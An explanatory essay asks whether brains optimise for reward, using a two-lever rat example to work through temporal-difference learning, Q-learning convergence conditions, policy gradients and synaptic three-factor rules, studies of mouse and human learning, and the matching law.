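# Does the brain's reinforcement learning optimise for reward, or only approximate it?

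## What would it mean for a brain to optimise for reward?

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward and punishment. A learner tries actions and comes to favour those that turn out better, without anyone having told it what to do. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021) point out in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?* that three fields use the term differently. In machine learning, it names a class of problems and the algorithms that solve them. Psychologists use it for a kind of learning observed in animals and people. Neuroscientists who study it usually look at one network of brain regions, in which cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine play a large part. These uses overlap. Computer scientists built the mathematical theory, and some of them took ideas from the psychology of conditioning, as Niv describes in *Reinforcement learning in the brain* (2009). Researchers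 now routinely use the theory to describe how brains learn.

In reinforcement learning theory, the learner aims to collect as much reward as it can. A brain might do the same, or its behaviour might only look as if it does. It is hard to say which, partly because "reward" and "optimise" each have several meanings, and the answer can depend on which ones we use.

### A rat at two levers

Imagine a rat in a box with two levers. On each trial, a light comes on, the rat presses one lever, and it gets either a food pellet or nothing. The left lever delivers a pellet on 80 per cent of presses and the right lever on 40 per cent. The feeder clicks a moment before each pellet drops.

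The rat is the *agent*. Its *state* is the information it bases its choice on, here the fact that the light is on. The theory usually assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The *actions* are the two presses. The *reward*, r, is a number, and an experimenter modelling the rat might set it to 1 for a pellet and 0 for nothing. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. One policy is to always press left, and another is to choose between the levers at random with equal probability.

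An agent that acts over time has to add up its rewards. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counted for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a food pellet on the next step counts in full, one a step later counts 0.9, and one a step after that counts 0.81. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three interpretations of γ. The agent may care more about early reward. The task may have a constant chance, 1 − γ at each step, of ending before the later reward arrives. Or γ may be a technical device that makes learning less noisy, which would fit with researchers generally testing trained agents without discounting.

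The readings differ over what counts as failing to optimise for reward. Suppose a rat can have one pellet now or two pellets ten steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two later pellets are worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7 of a pellet now, so a rat that takes the single pellet maximises its discounted return but gets fewer pellets.

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from there, which depends on its policy. Here we ignore later trials and assume that the click comes one step after the light and the pellet one step after the click. The click has a value of 1 because a pellet is certain to follow. The light has a value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for a rat that always presses left, but only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for a rat that presses each lever half the time.

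No rat knows these figures at the start. *Temporal-difference learning* is a way of finding them by trial and error, and it works by correcting each prediction with the surprise that follows it. The surprise is the *reward prediction error*, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the rat has just left and s′ is the state it has reached. The error δ is the reward received plus the discounted estimated value of s′, minus the estimated value of s. Suppose the rat values the light at 0.5 and has learned that the click is worth 1. It presses left and hears the click. It has eaten nothing yet, so r = 0, and δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, which means things are going better than predicted. The learning rule then raises V(light) by a fraction of the error. If that fraction is one tenth, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.54. When the pellet drops, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the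 rat already expected the pellet after hearing the click. If the feeder had jammed after the click, the error would have been −1.

The same prediction error can also train the policy. Niv describes an actor-critic arrangement, in which a critic learns the values and passes its prediction errors to an actor. The actor makes the action just taken more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. The click therefore strengthens the left press before any food arrives. This partly solves *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier actions should be strengthened when a reward comes.

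### Three things called reward

In the example, "reward" refers to three things. The first is the pellet, an outcome in the world. The second is the brain's internal evaluation of the pellet, which is high when the rat is hungry and low when it is full. The third is the 1 in the equation, a number that an experimenter chose.

Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, notes that the eye has receptors for light and the tongue has receptors for taste, but no sense organ has receptors for reward. The brain assigns a food pellet its value, which is not a physical property of the pellet. Schultz therefore defines rewards by their effects on behaviour. They produce learning, attract and guide choice, and give pleasure, and on the learning side anything that brings an individual back for more counts as a reward. This definition works well in the laboratory, but it causes a problem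 when asking whether brains optimise for reward. If a reward is by definition whatever an animal returns to, then every animal pursues reward and no experiment could show otherwise.

The number a model assigns to a reward can also differ from the animal's own evaluation of it. Suppose the rat is full after thirty pellets and goes to sleep in a corner. The model still counts every pellet as 1, so by its count the rat is now missing out on reward, but by the rat's own evaluation it may be doing as well as it can. Any finding that an animal "fails to maximise reward" therefore depends on whether the experimenter counted reward by the model's number or by the animal's evaluation.

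In the standard theory, reward must both supply the signal that updates the learner's values and be what the learner is trying to get. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) suggests that different things may fill these two roles in living creatures. The updating signal ought to be something simple and innate, such as the response to high-calorie food, but what a person is trying to get may be neither simple nor innate. A modeller can stipulate that one quantity fills both roles, but whether anything in a brain does is an open question.

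Dopamine might also be called "reward", but on the usual reading it is none of the three. An older hypothesis held that it was the brain's reward signal. Niv describes recordings from monkeys that contradicted this. Dopamine cells fired when juice came unannounced, but once a tone reliably came first, they fired at the tone and stopped firing at the juice, even though the monkeys were by then licking in anticipation. If the cells had been signalling reward, they should have kept firing at the juice. The shift to the tone fits a prediction error, which moved the same way in the rat's case, where it was 0.4 at the click and 0 at the pellet. The common view is therefore that dopamine activity corresponds to δ and not to r, although Jensen notes that more recent findings have challenged the simple version of this view.

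### Four senses of "optimises"

Someone who claims that a brain optimises for reward may mean any of these:

1. It *follows the reward gradient*. On average, each step of learning raises the reward that the agent can expect.
2. It *earns the maximum*. Once its behaviour has settled, it collects as much reward as the task allows.
3. It *chooses by expected reward*. It forecasts what each action will bring and takes the action with the best forecast.
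4. It *pursues the signal*. It seeks the internal reward signal even when someone has separated that signal from the outcomes that normally cause it.

An item on the list can hold without the one below it, as the rat example shows.

After several thousand trials in the box, a rat presses left every time the light comes on. It earns 0.8 pellets a trial, the most any policy can earn in this box. But the press may by now be a pure habit that the light triggers, without the rat representing or forecasting a pellet at that moment. This is called *model-free* control, in which the animal acts from stored values or response tendencies. In *model-based* control, the animal uses a model of the world to work out the consequences of each action. Only model-based control counts here as choosing by expected reward, so a rat that merely stores one number per lever, with no record of what the number stood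 for, does not qualify.

A rat that does forecast remembers what each lever has delivered, considers how much it wants that, and presses the lever with the better prospect. Suppose it tries each lever twice on its first day. The left lever has a one in twenty-five chance of giving nothing both times (0.2 × 0.2). If that happens and the right lever pays once, the rat forecasts no pellets from the left and a pellet from every second press on the right. It then keeps pressing right, because it never collects more evidence about the left. It settles at 0.4 pellets a trial, half of what was available, even though every choice was the best by its own forecast. Jensen describes a related weakness in a simulated grid, where an agent that always took the best-looking step never learned the worth of squares it rarely visited. That agent still found the best route, but Jensen warns that such an agent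 can easily settle on a worse one in more complicated surroundings.

Following the gradient does not guarantee the maximum either. If p is the share of presses that go to the left lever, the rat can expect 0.4 + 0.4p pellets a press, and a learning step that moves p from 0.50 to 0.55 raises this from 0.60 to 0.62. But if the experimenter adds a jackpot of a hundred pellets for every twenty right presses in a row, a rat that pressed only right would average 5.4 pellets a press. A rat that begins by pressing both levers equally often has about one chance in a million of making any given run of twenty presses all to the right. If learning can change only how often it presses left, small shifts to the left will still increase its reward, until it presses only left and gets 0.8 pellets a press. According to Niv, theorists have shown that the actor-critic method climbs to a local maximum in some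 cases, but there is no general guarantee that it reaches the best policy.

In the reverse case, with the jackpot removed again, a rat born with a strong preference for the left earns 0.8 pellets from its first day, without learning anything.

To test whether a rat pursues the signal itself, suppose the experimenter adds a third lever, connected to an electrode, that triggers the rat's internal evaluation without delivering food. A rat that abandons the pellets for this lever is pursuing the signal. It now earns no pellets but may be earning the maximum internal evaluation, so whether it optimises for reward depends on which of the three rewards one means. The rat need not be forecasting anything, since repeated strengthening could have made pressing the lever a habit. A rat that forecasts food and cares about food would leave the third lever alone and keep choosing by how many pellets it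 expects.

### Where the question comes from

In reinforcement learning theory, the agent's aim is to find the policy π that maximises J(π), Jensen's notation for the expected discounted sum of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" goes further, holding that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) aims to specify what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, rather than to affirm or refute it. So even before we consider the brain, goals can be translated into reward only under certain conditions.

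All of this defines the problem an agent faces, but not what goes on inside an agent that has learned to cope with it. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people had confused the two, and that an agent trained by reward need not aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a later question on the online forum LessWrong, asked for proofs, or failing those for experiments, that show which learning algorithms treat reward as their target. Seth Herd, who had done research on dopamine and decision-making, replied that people do optimise for reward, but badly. He admitted that his answer was theoretical, not the empirical one requested. The asker then said that neuroscience literature would also be welcome, as would any theory that made useful predictions or gave conditions.

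Neuroscience could reasonably be expected to help, since it can record brain activity in animals as they learn from reward. But the claim that "people optimise, badly" is hard to test as it stands, because it has several possible meanings. It could mean that people choose actions by predicting reward but predict it poorly, that their learning is stuck at a local optimum, or that they seek the reward signal itself but haven't found a way to stimulate it directly.

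### Why a successful rat settles nothing

Suppose an experimenter has records of four rats that all press the left lever on nearly every trial. The first learned to do this in small steps. The second was born with a preference for the left. The third predicts pellets and was lucky early on. The fourth seeks the internal signal, and can get it only through pellets because the box has no electrode. Once their behaviour has settled, their records are the same. Collecting a great deal of reward is therefore consistent with all four senses of "optimises", and records from more rats of the same kind would not show which sense applies.

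Eckstein and colleagues point out that an infinite number of algorithms would fit any set of choices equally well, so a good fit between a reinforcement-learning model and an animal's behaviour shows only that the animal could have used that algorithm. For example, in data from 187 participants who had learned by feedback how to respond to stimuli, a standard reinforcement-learning model showed no change in learning rate with age when there were three stimuli, and a clear rise when there were five. Adding working memory to the model removed the contradiction. With three stimuli, the participants had mostly just remembered the right answers, which their scores alone would not have revealed, and the standard model had treated this as reward-driven learning.

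An animal's failure to behave optimally by the theory's standard doesn't settle whether it optimises, any more than success does. Niv observes that the failure may reveal the limits under which the animal's brain works, or it may mean that the animal is optimising something other than the reward assumed in the model. Researchers with enough freedom to redefine the reward afterwards can reconcile almost any result with the claim that the animal optimises.

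The four rats behave differently when the box changes. Adding a jackpot on the right shows that a rat can have climbed the gradient and still be far from the maximum. If the experimenter makes the pellets nauseating and then tests the rats with the feeder empty (*outcome devaluation*), a rat that forecasts should stop pressing at once, while a rat acting from habit should keep pressing. The rat that is after the signal would leave the food for an electrode. These changes work as tests only if the experimenter has said beforehand whether "reward" means the pellet, the evaluation or the number.

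## When does a reward-driven learning rule find the most reward available?

The rat that had bad luck on its first day settled for half the pellets it could have had. Mathematicians have found conditions that rule out that kind of failure for a few learning rules, which fall into two families. A value learner estimates how much reward each action leads to and uses those estimates to choose. A policy learner adjusts its tendencies to act directly and need not estimate what each action is worth. The guarantee for value learners is stronger, but no animal fully meets its conditions. A synapse might come close to meeting the conditions of the weaker guarantee for policy learners.

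### What Q-learning guarantees

The best-known result concerns *Q-learning*, a kind of temporal-difference learning that Christopher Watkins set out in his doctoral thesis of 1989. Instead of one value V(s) for each state, a Q-learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state. When it takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, it changes that number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

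The step size α is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects. The term in brackets is the usual reward prediction error, except that the new state is given the value of the best action available there, whatever the learner does next. A Q-learner can therefore learn the value of the best actions even while it often takes worse ones. A rat that presses the two levers at random will still learn (ignoring later trials, as before) that a left press is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and a right press 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

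Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that these numbers converge, with probability 1, on the true values under the best possible policy. A learner that has them can earn the maximum by always taking the action with the highest number. The proof needs the following:

- The state captures everything in the past that bears on what happens next, and the rules of the task stay fixed.
- The learner tries every action in every state without end.
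- The step sizes shrink at the right pace. For each action in each state they must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to something finite.
- The learner keeps a table, with a separate entry for each action in each state.
- Rewards stay within some limit.

Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy the condition on step sizes, and amount to taking a plain average of everything so far. Steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink too fast, so the learner's initial guess keeps about 29 per cent of the weight in the estimate however long learning continues. A fixed step of 0.1 fails because it never shrinks. With that step, the estimate for a lever that gives a reward 80 per cent of the time keeps varying around 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

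Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring endless tries is a strong condition, but point out that when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee finding the best policy with a finite number of tries. Any finite run of presses can be misleading, as it was for the unlucky rat.

The theorem also covers only the learned values, not the behaviour. A rat that has learned perfect values but still presses at random on one trial in ten earns 0.78 pellets a trial instead of the maximum 0.8. To earn the maximum, it has to reduce its exploration to zero, but slowly enough that it still tries everything infinitely often. For "on-policy" learners, whose values reflect only their own behaviour, Singh and colleagues note that a convergence proof has to specify the exploration in more detail than a proof for Q-learning does.

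### Which of the conditions a brain breaks

A brain probably meets the limit on rewards, since neurons can fire only so fast. The other conditions are doubtful.

*A complete state.* The animal's state must include whatever it needs to predict reward. Suppose the left lever delivers a pellet on odd trials and the right lever on even ones. A rat that remembers which lever delivered the last pellet can earn one every time. A rat whose state contains only the light will average half a pellet a trial, no matter how long it learns, because each lever seems to deliver pellets at random half the time. Animals do build richer states out of memory, so how badly this condition fails depends on the task and the species. The rules of the task must also stay fixed, and this condition can fail too. A pellet is worth less to a full rat, so the rewards drift during a session unless the state includes hunger.

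*Endless trying.* An animal's life is finite, and it may not survive trying some actions even once. The number of states also grows quickly as each state includes more history. If the state had to include the last twenty presses in full, there would be over a million states, and a rat that visited a new one every minute would need two years to visit them all.

A brain has good reason to break the rule that learning steps must shrink. When payoffs change, a rat with a fixed step does better, even though its estimates never quite converge. Suppose the two levers swap payoffs after the rat has pressed left ten thousand times. A rat that shrinks its steps by averaging over its whole history needs another ten thousand left presses to lower its estimate for the left lever from 0.8 to 0.6. With a fixed step of 0.1, it needs about seven.

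The guarantee that Q-learning will find the most reward assumes a table, with a separate value for each action in each situation. An animal never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to generalise, and it uses the same synapses for many situations. Changing one value therefore changes others. When values share parameters like this, Q-learning loses its guarantee, and in some small constructed examples its estimates grow without limit.

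The theorem's conditions are sufficient for finding the most reward but not necessary, so violating them doesn't show that brains fall short. A rat choosing between two levers, for example, can do perfectly well while violating most of them. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that a brain will get the most reward available in general.

### Policy gradients and why they stop at local maxima

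A policy learner has adjustable parameters, θ (theta), that set how likely it is to take each action. It would like to change them in whatever direction raises the expected return J fastest. That direction is the gradient, ∇J, and the obvious difficulty is that the learner doesn't know how reward depends on its actions. The *policy gradient theorem* gets around this:

∇J(θ) = E[ Q^π(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

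Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in parameters that makes the action more likely. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking that action and then following the current policy. E is the average over the states and actions that the learner encounters. The learner should raise the probability of each action in proportion to the return that follows it. It can do this by acting and observing the returns, without a model of the task.

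The simplest way of doing this is REINFORCE, a family of rules from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The learner acts for a while, notes the return Rₜ that actually followed each action, and uses it in place of Q:

Δθ = α Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Williams showed that the average update lies along the gradient of expected reward when reward is immediate, and in some limited cases when it is delayed.

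Rₜ must be the whole return, not just the next reward. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes an animal that must perform a chain of correct actions, each with a small negative reward, to get food after the last one. If learning depends on immediate reward alone, the animal masters the last action but learns nothing about the earlier ones, because right and wrong moves bring the same negative reward. It can learn the whole chain if value spreads back from the last action to the earlier ones, as it spread from the pellet to the click. A REINFORCE learner instead credits every action with the food at the end. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, warn that many experiments can't show the difference between reward and return because they use "bandit" tasks like the two levers, where each choice stands alone and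 the two are the same. When present choices affect later reward, a synaptic rule that uses only immediate reward can settle on the matching law, in which each option's share of choices equals its share of reward, even if another pattern would earn more.

Even with the full return, a gradient shows only how reward changes for policies close to the current one. The learner can therefore stop at a local optimum, where every small change reduces reward, even if a very different policy would earn more. This is why the rat never found the jackpot for twenty right presses in a row. With suitably shrinking steps, theorists can usually prove that a policy-gradient learner reaches a local optimum, but in general they can't prove that it reaches the best policy.

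### A gradient step by hand

Suppose the left lever pays with probability 0.8 and the right lever now pays with probability 0.2. The rat has one preference parameter θ and presses left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). It starts at θ = 0, so it presses each lever half the time. For this policy, ∇ log π is 1 − p after a left press and −p after a right press, which here means +0.5 and −0.5. REINFORCE multiplies that by the reward. Leaving out the step size α, four things can happen on a trial:

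| Trial | Probability | Step | Step with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, pellet | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Left, nothing | 0.1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Right, pellet | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Right, nothing | 0.4 | 0 | +0.25 |

The average step is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15. The rat can expect 0.2 + 0.6p pellets a trial, which changes with θ at a rate of 0.6 × p(1 − p), or 0.15 at p = 0.5. So the rat's step equals the true slope on average, even though the rat doesn't know either payoff.

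Individual steps vary widely, with a variance of 0.1025 and so a standard deviation of 0.32, more than twice the average step. The usual remedy, shown in the last column, is to subtract a *baseline* from the reward before multiplying. Here the baseline is the average reward, 0.5. The mean step is still 0.15, because left and right presses are equally common and push in opposite directions by equal amounts, so subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the average step. But the variance falls to 0.04. Without the baseline, the rat would need about two and a half times as many trials to estimate the slope equally well.

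A policy learner can do badly at this task even though there is no local maximum where it could get stuck. If the rat starts with a strong preference for the right lever and presses left only once in a hundred trials, the slope is 0.006 instead of 0.15. The rat will eventually learn to press the left lever, but its learning starts 25 times more slowly.

### How a synapse could follow the gradient

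Now let a single neuron make the choice. If it fires (y = 1) the rat presses left, and if it stays silent (y = 0) the rat presses right. It receives input x through a synapse of strength w, and the stronger the input, the higher its probability p of firing. With the same S-shaped curve as before, REINFORCE becomes a rule for the synapse:

Δw = α (R − b) (y − p) x

Neuroscientists call this a *three-factor rule*. The first factor is x, the activity of the sending cell. The second is y − p, the receiving cell's response minus its expected response. The third is R − b, reward minus a baseline. A chemical signal broadcasts the same value of R − b to every synapse, and dopamine is the usual candidate for that signal. With x = 1 and p = 0.5, the rule produces exactly the steps in the table. The synapse needs no information about the lever, the feeder or the other synapses. Because reward arrives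 late, some chemical trace of x(y − p) has to last at the synapse until the broadcast comes.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, cite several theoretical studies in which reward-dependent changes at synapses implement policy learning of this kind. In an early proposal from 2003, Sebastian Seung put the randomness in the synapse itself. When a signal arrives, chance determines whether the synapse releases transmitter, and in Seung's model a reward makes whichever just happened more likely to happen again.

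The difficult factor is y − p, because the cell produces only its actual, noisy response, y, and the synapse also needs a value for p to compare it with. A running average of the cell's recent activity might work, but it could easily be slightly wrong, and then the baseline would matter far more than it did in the table.

If the left lever yields a reward of 0.45 and the right lever 0.55, the neuron should fire less, and the true slope is −0.025. Suppose the synapse uses an expected activity of 0.4 when the true value is 0.5. Without a baseline, its average step is 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.4 = +0.025, so it strengthens and the rat drifts towards the worse lever. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 returns the average step to −0.025, even though the synapse still uses the wrong expected activity.

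Nicolas Frémaux, Henning Sprekeler and Wulfram Gerstner showed in 2010 that a large class of reward-driven learning rules contain a term that depends on how reward varies with the cell's firing, and an unwanted term unrelated to which behaviour earned the reward. The unwanted term vanishes if the broadcast signal carries reward minus expected reward, with a separate expectation for each task and stimulus. A brain that learns several things at once therefore needs a critic, a system that predicts the reward for each of them. Suppose food usually follows a bright light and rarely follows a dim one. If the brain subtracted a single overall average, the signal would be mostly positive under the bright light and mostly negative under the dim one, whatever the cell did.

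Simulations also support this. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained artificial networks with REINFORCE and used a second network to supply the baseline. Once trained, the networks could perform their tasks without the second network. They could sometimes learn without it too, but much less reliably.

Learning also slows as the network grows, because every synapse receives the same broadcast reward signal, and the effects of all the other neurons on that signal are noise for any one synapse. Suppose the reward is the fraction of N neurons that fire, each with probability one half. A synapse onto one of them has an average step of 0.25/N, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.25/√N. With a hundred neurons, the noise on a single trial is ten times the signal. The average step takes about a hundred trials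 to stand out from the noise, and with a million neurons it takes about a million.

García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, describe the same weakness in all methods that try random changes and keep what works. These methods converge more slowly and need more samples, especially when there are many parameters. Engineers avoid the problem with backpropagation, which calculates each connection's share of the error, but the researchers call it biologically implausible. They also report that recent variants of random search match backpropagation in some artificial networks, so network size may be less of an obstacle than the simple calculation suggests. A three-factor rule with a good baseline follows the gradient on average, but averaging out the noise may take more time than an animal has.

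### Does learning a policy require values?

The REINFORCE rat without a baseline stores only its preference for the left lever, not the fact that the lever yields 0.8. In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) propose this as a minimal model of how animals learn to act. Most models in neuroscience have the animal compare learned values, but Bennett and colleagues review behavioural and neural findings that they think policy gradients explain more simply. A later study supports their view. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington and colleagues (2023) found that a REINFORCE-type model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a value-learning model did.

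Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains normally compute value, which they define as a number for the worth of a single item on one scale that covers food, water and free time alike. People's preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single scale allows. Different ways of measuring what something is worth to a person give different answers. Brain activity that rises with value may instead reflect attention, vigour or a planned movement. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein warn that, in neural recordings, a neuron that encodes only the probability of choosing an option can be mistaken for one that encodes the option's value, even in a learner that computes no values.

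Fox and Loewenstein take these criticisms seriously but don't accept policy gradients as the solution. The policy gradient theorem contains Q, and the return Rₜ in REINFORCE is a single-sample estimate of Q. A policy learner therefore still computes values, but it keeps its policy and discards each value after one use, whereas a value learner keeps its values and derives a policy from them at each choice. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) also disputes the claim that policy gradients bypass value. Fox and Loewenstein also disagree that policy learning is simply more economical. It may give the experimenter fewer parameters to fit, but a REINFORCE learner has to remember a whole episode until the return is known, whereas a temporal-difference learner can update after every step and then forget it.

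Part of this disagreement is about the word "value". Hayden and Niv say they are arguing about the worth of single items, not the expected sum of future rewards, which is the quantity Fox and Loewenstein find in the theorem. The rest is about what the brain stores, and the work on synapses bears on that question. If the baseline has to differ from one situation to the next, even a policy learner must keep a lasting estimate of how much reward each situation brings, though it doesn't need one for each action. A brain could therefore store the values of situations without ever choosing by comparing the values of its options. In that case, Bennett and colleagues would be right about choice, and Fox and Loewenstein would be right about learning.

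Fox and Loewenstein's other point matters more for whether brains optimise. Value appears in both families of rules because modellers chose the same objective for both, the expected sum of exponentially discounted rewards. In using it, they assume that the learner is indifferent to risk and sees the full state of its world. Researchers have questioned both assumptions for animals. For example, a rat that prefers one certain pellet to an even chance of three is choosing badly by the standard objective, but it may be optimising a different one. Replacing the value learner in the model with a policy learner wouldn't help to determine which explanation is right.

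### Do animals' updates follow the gradient?

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, tried to work out the learning rule from the behaviour of 13 mice, using 6,000 trials from each. On every trial a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, at a contrast from zero to full, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side and earn water. The mice began at chance and ended above 70 per cent correct.

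The analysis describes a mouse's policy by its bias towards a side and by how strongly the pattern influences its choice. A statistical model infers how these two weights changed from trial to trial, and splits each change into a part that a learning rule prescribes and random noise. The measure of success is the share of the squared change that is in the prescribed direction.

For plain REINFORCE, with one learning rate for both weights, the average share was 30 per cent. Even when Ashwood and colleagues simulated a mouse that did use REINFORCE, with realistic noise, the share was only 53 per cent. Allowing each weight its own learning rate fitted most of the mice better, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Also giving each weight its own baseline raised the share to 92 per cent. Data from 19 rats that had to compare the loudness of two tones showed the same pattern.

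Ashwood and colleagues conclude that an animal's update on a given trial does not point in the direction that maximises expected reward. That is a fair reading of the fits, because in every mouse the bias changed faster than the response to the pattern, and unequal learning rates turn the update away from the direction of steepest increase. But as long as both rates are positive, the average update still moves towards higher expected reward.

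Many of the baselines were below 0 or above 1, outside the range of the rewards, so some updates had the wrong sign. But the two-lever example showed that a constant baseline of any size drops out of the average. If the rat in that example has a baseline of −1, every press makes the rat more likely to repeat it, with a step of 1 after a pellet and 0.5 after nothing. The mean step is still 0.15, but the variance is 0.60, fifteen times what it was with a baseline of 0.5. A mouse like this follows the reward gradient on average, but very inefficiently.

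An odd baseline could also reflect something missing from the model. A tendency to repeat the last choice, regardless of reward, would look much like a negative baseline, and Ashwood and colleagues list dependence on past choices among the things they left out. They also did not compare their rules with standard temporal-difference models, and the best-fitting rule varied considerably between animals. The study is therefore good evidence that mice do not follow the reward gradient exactly, but it leaves open whether their learning increases reward on average.

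### Human practice as a policy gradient

Motor practice is a natural place to look for policy gradients because it changes both the average and the spread of people's movements. In *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning*, a reviewed preprint in eLife, Haith (2026) models three existing experiments with one rule. The learner draws each movement from a bell-shaped distribution. If the result beats the recent average, the centre of the distribution moves towards the movement just made, and if it falls short, the centre moves away. A companion rule adjusts the spread.

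In the first task, people swung a virtual ball around a post to hit a skittle, choosing the angle and speed of release. Over about 2,000 throws, they first shifted towards better combinations of angle and speed and then, more slowly, reduced their scatter. The model did the same, but its initial shift was slower.

In the second task, 13 people steered a cursor with both hands, using a deliberately confusing mapping from hand movements to cursor movements. Starting from random settings, the model needed about 1,000 trials to perform as well as people did at the start. When it started from each person's early performance instead, its improvement closely resembled theirs. Haith suggests that people first reason about the task, and that something like a policy gradient then takes over.

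In the third task, people guided a cursor through a narrow arc by moving the wrist. Researchers had considered this learning to execute a known movement more cleanly. Haith treated it as learning to choose better sequences of six intermediate targets. Over about 1,000 trials, the model's success rate rose much as people's did.

The rule's match to human behaviour across three tasks is less impressive than it might seem, partly because Haith chose the learning rates (0.07, 0.1 and 0.2) to make the model improve at roughly the human pace. In the cursor task, Haith also gave the spread a separate, slower rate of 0.02. The definition of reward was a modelling choice too. In the skittles task, it was how close the ball came to the skittle, not whether the skittle fell. Haith reports that the basic pattern held under other definitions, such as squared distance, but nobody measured what the participants'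 brains were evaluating.

One eLife reviewer was not surprised that a bell curve with an adjustable centre and spread could reproduce people getting more accurate and less variable. The reviewer also pointed out that participants could see which way they had missed, so they could have corrected the error directly instead of inferring a direction from a single score. The preprint offers no prediction that would distinguish learning from the visible error from learning from the score. In its assessment, eLife called the evidence convincing but said the work falls short of a general theory.

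Experiments that tell people only whether they succeeded or failed come closer to testing the rule, because the feedback doesn't show them which direction to correct in. In those tasks, people vary their movements more after a failure. Haith says the basic rule does not predict this, and suggests that people may do it to cope with so little feedback. Another reviewer replied that the rule can increase variability as well as reduce it, and asked for simulations of both kinds of task.

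## Why do animals match their choices to reward when another pattern would earn more?

Given two sources of food, pigeons divide their pecks in proportion to the food they get from each. The same rule describes the choices of monkeys, mice and honeybees. In some tasks, pigeons move towards this split and keep to it even though another would earn them more food. A learner that followed the reward gradient, even imprecisely, should instead drift towards the split that earns more.

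The psychologist Richard Herrnstein, in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961), let three hungry pigeons peck at two keys. A separate timer for each key made grain available at irregular moments, and the grain then waited until the bird pecked that key. In one arrangement the timers averaged 1.8 minutes for one key and 9 minutes for the other, so the richer key offered 83 per cent of the food. After weeks on each arrangement, the share of pecks that a bird gave to a key differed by at most about 8 per cent from the share of its food that the key supplied. This is the *matching law*:

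Nₐ / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ) = Iₐ / (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)

Here Nₐ is the number of times the animal chose option a, and Iₐ is the total reward it got from that option. Reward in this section means the outcome in the world, such as grain or money. If the matching law holds, the average reward per choice, Iₐ/Nₐ, is the same for every option the animal uses.

The matching law is easy to confuse with *probability matching*, in which an animal divides its choices in proportion to each option's odds of paying. If the left lever pays on 80 per cent of presses and the right lever on 40 per cent, a probability-matching rat presses left two times in three and earns an average of 0.67 pellets a trial. This breaks the matching law, because the left lever gets 67 per cent of the presses but supplies 80 per cent of the pellets. Since the levers' odds are fixed and unequal, the rat can satisfy the law only by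 pressing one lever exclusively. If it picks the left one, it earns the maximum average of 0.8 pellets a trial. Pressing only the right lever also satisfies the law, but a rat that ever samples the left will find that it pays better. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, insist on keeping the two ideas apart because, in a task this simple, maximising reward satisfies the matching law but not probability matching.

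### When equal returns are the best returns

Herrnstein's pigeons faced a different problem, because their grain waited for them. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, describes a version with separate trials. Suppose that before each trial the feeder loads an empty left lever with probability 0.4 and an empty right lever with probability 0.1, and that a loaded pellet stays until the rat presses. Experimenters call this *baiting*. The longer the rat neglects a lever, the likelier it is to find a pellet there. If the chance of loading is b, and the rat presses the lever on a random fraction p of trials, each press returns on average

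b / (b + p(1 − b))

pellets. The returns from the two levers are equal when the rat presses left on six trials in seven. It then earns 0.44 pellets a trial, against 0.40 for pressing only left, and no other random mixture does better. On this schedule, a small increase in p brings in extra pellets at a rate equal to the square of the lever's return. Equal returns therefore mean that the rat has nothing to gain by shifting a few presses from one lever to the other.

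*Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* (2016) states that matching is the best probabilistic behaviour on such schedules, but that a fixed sequence earns more. In the example, repeatedly pressing left six times and then right once earns 0.45.

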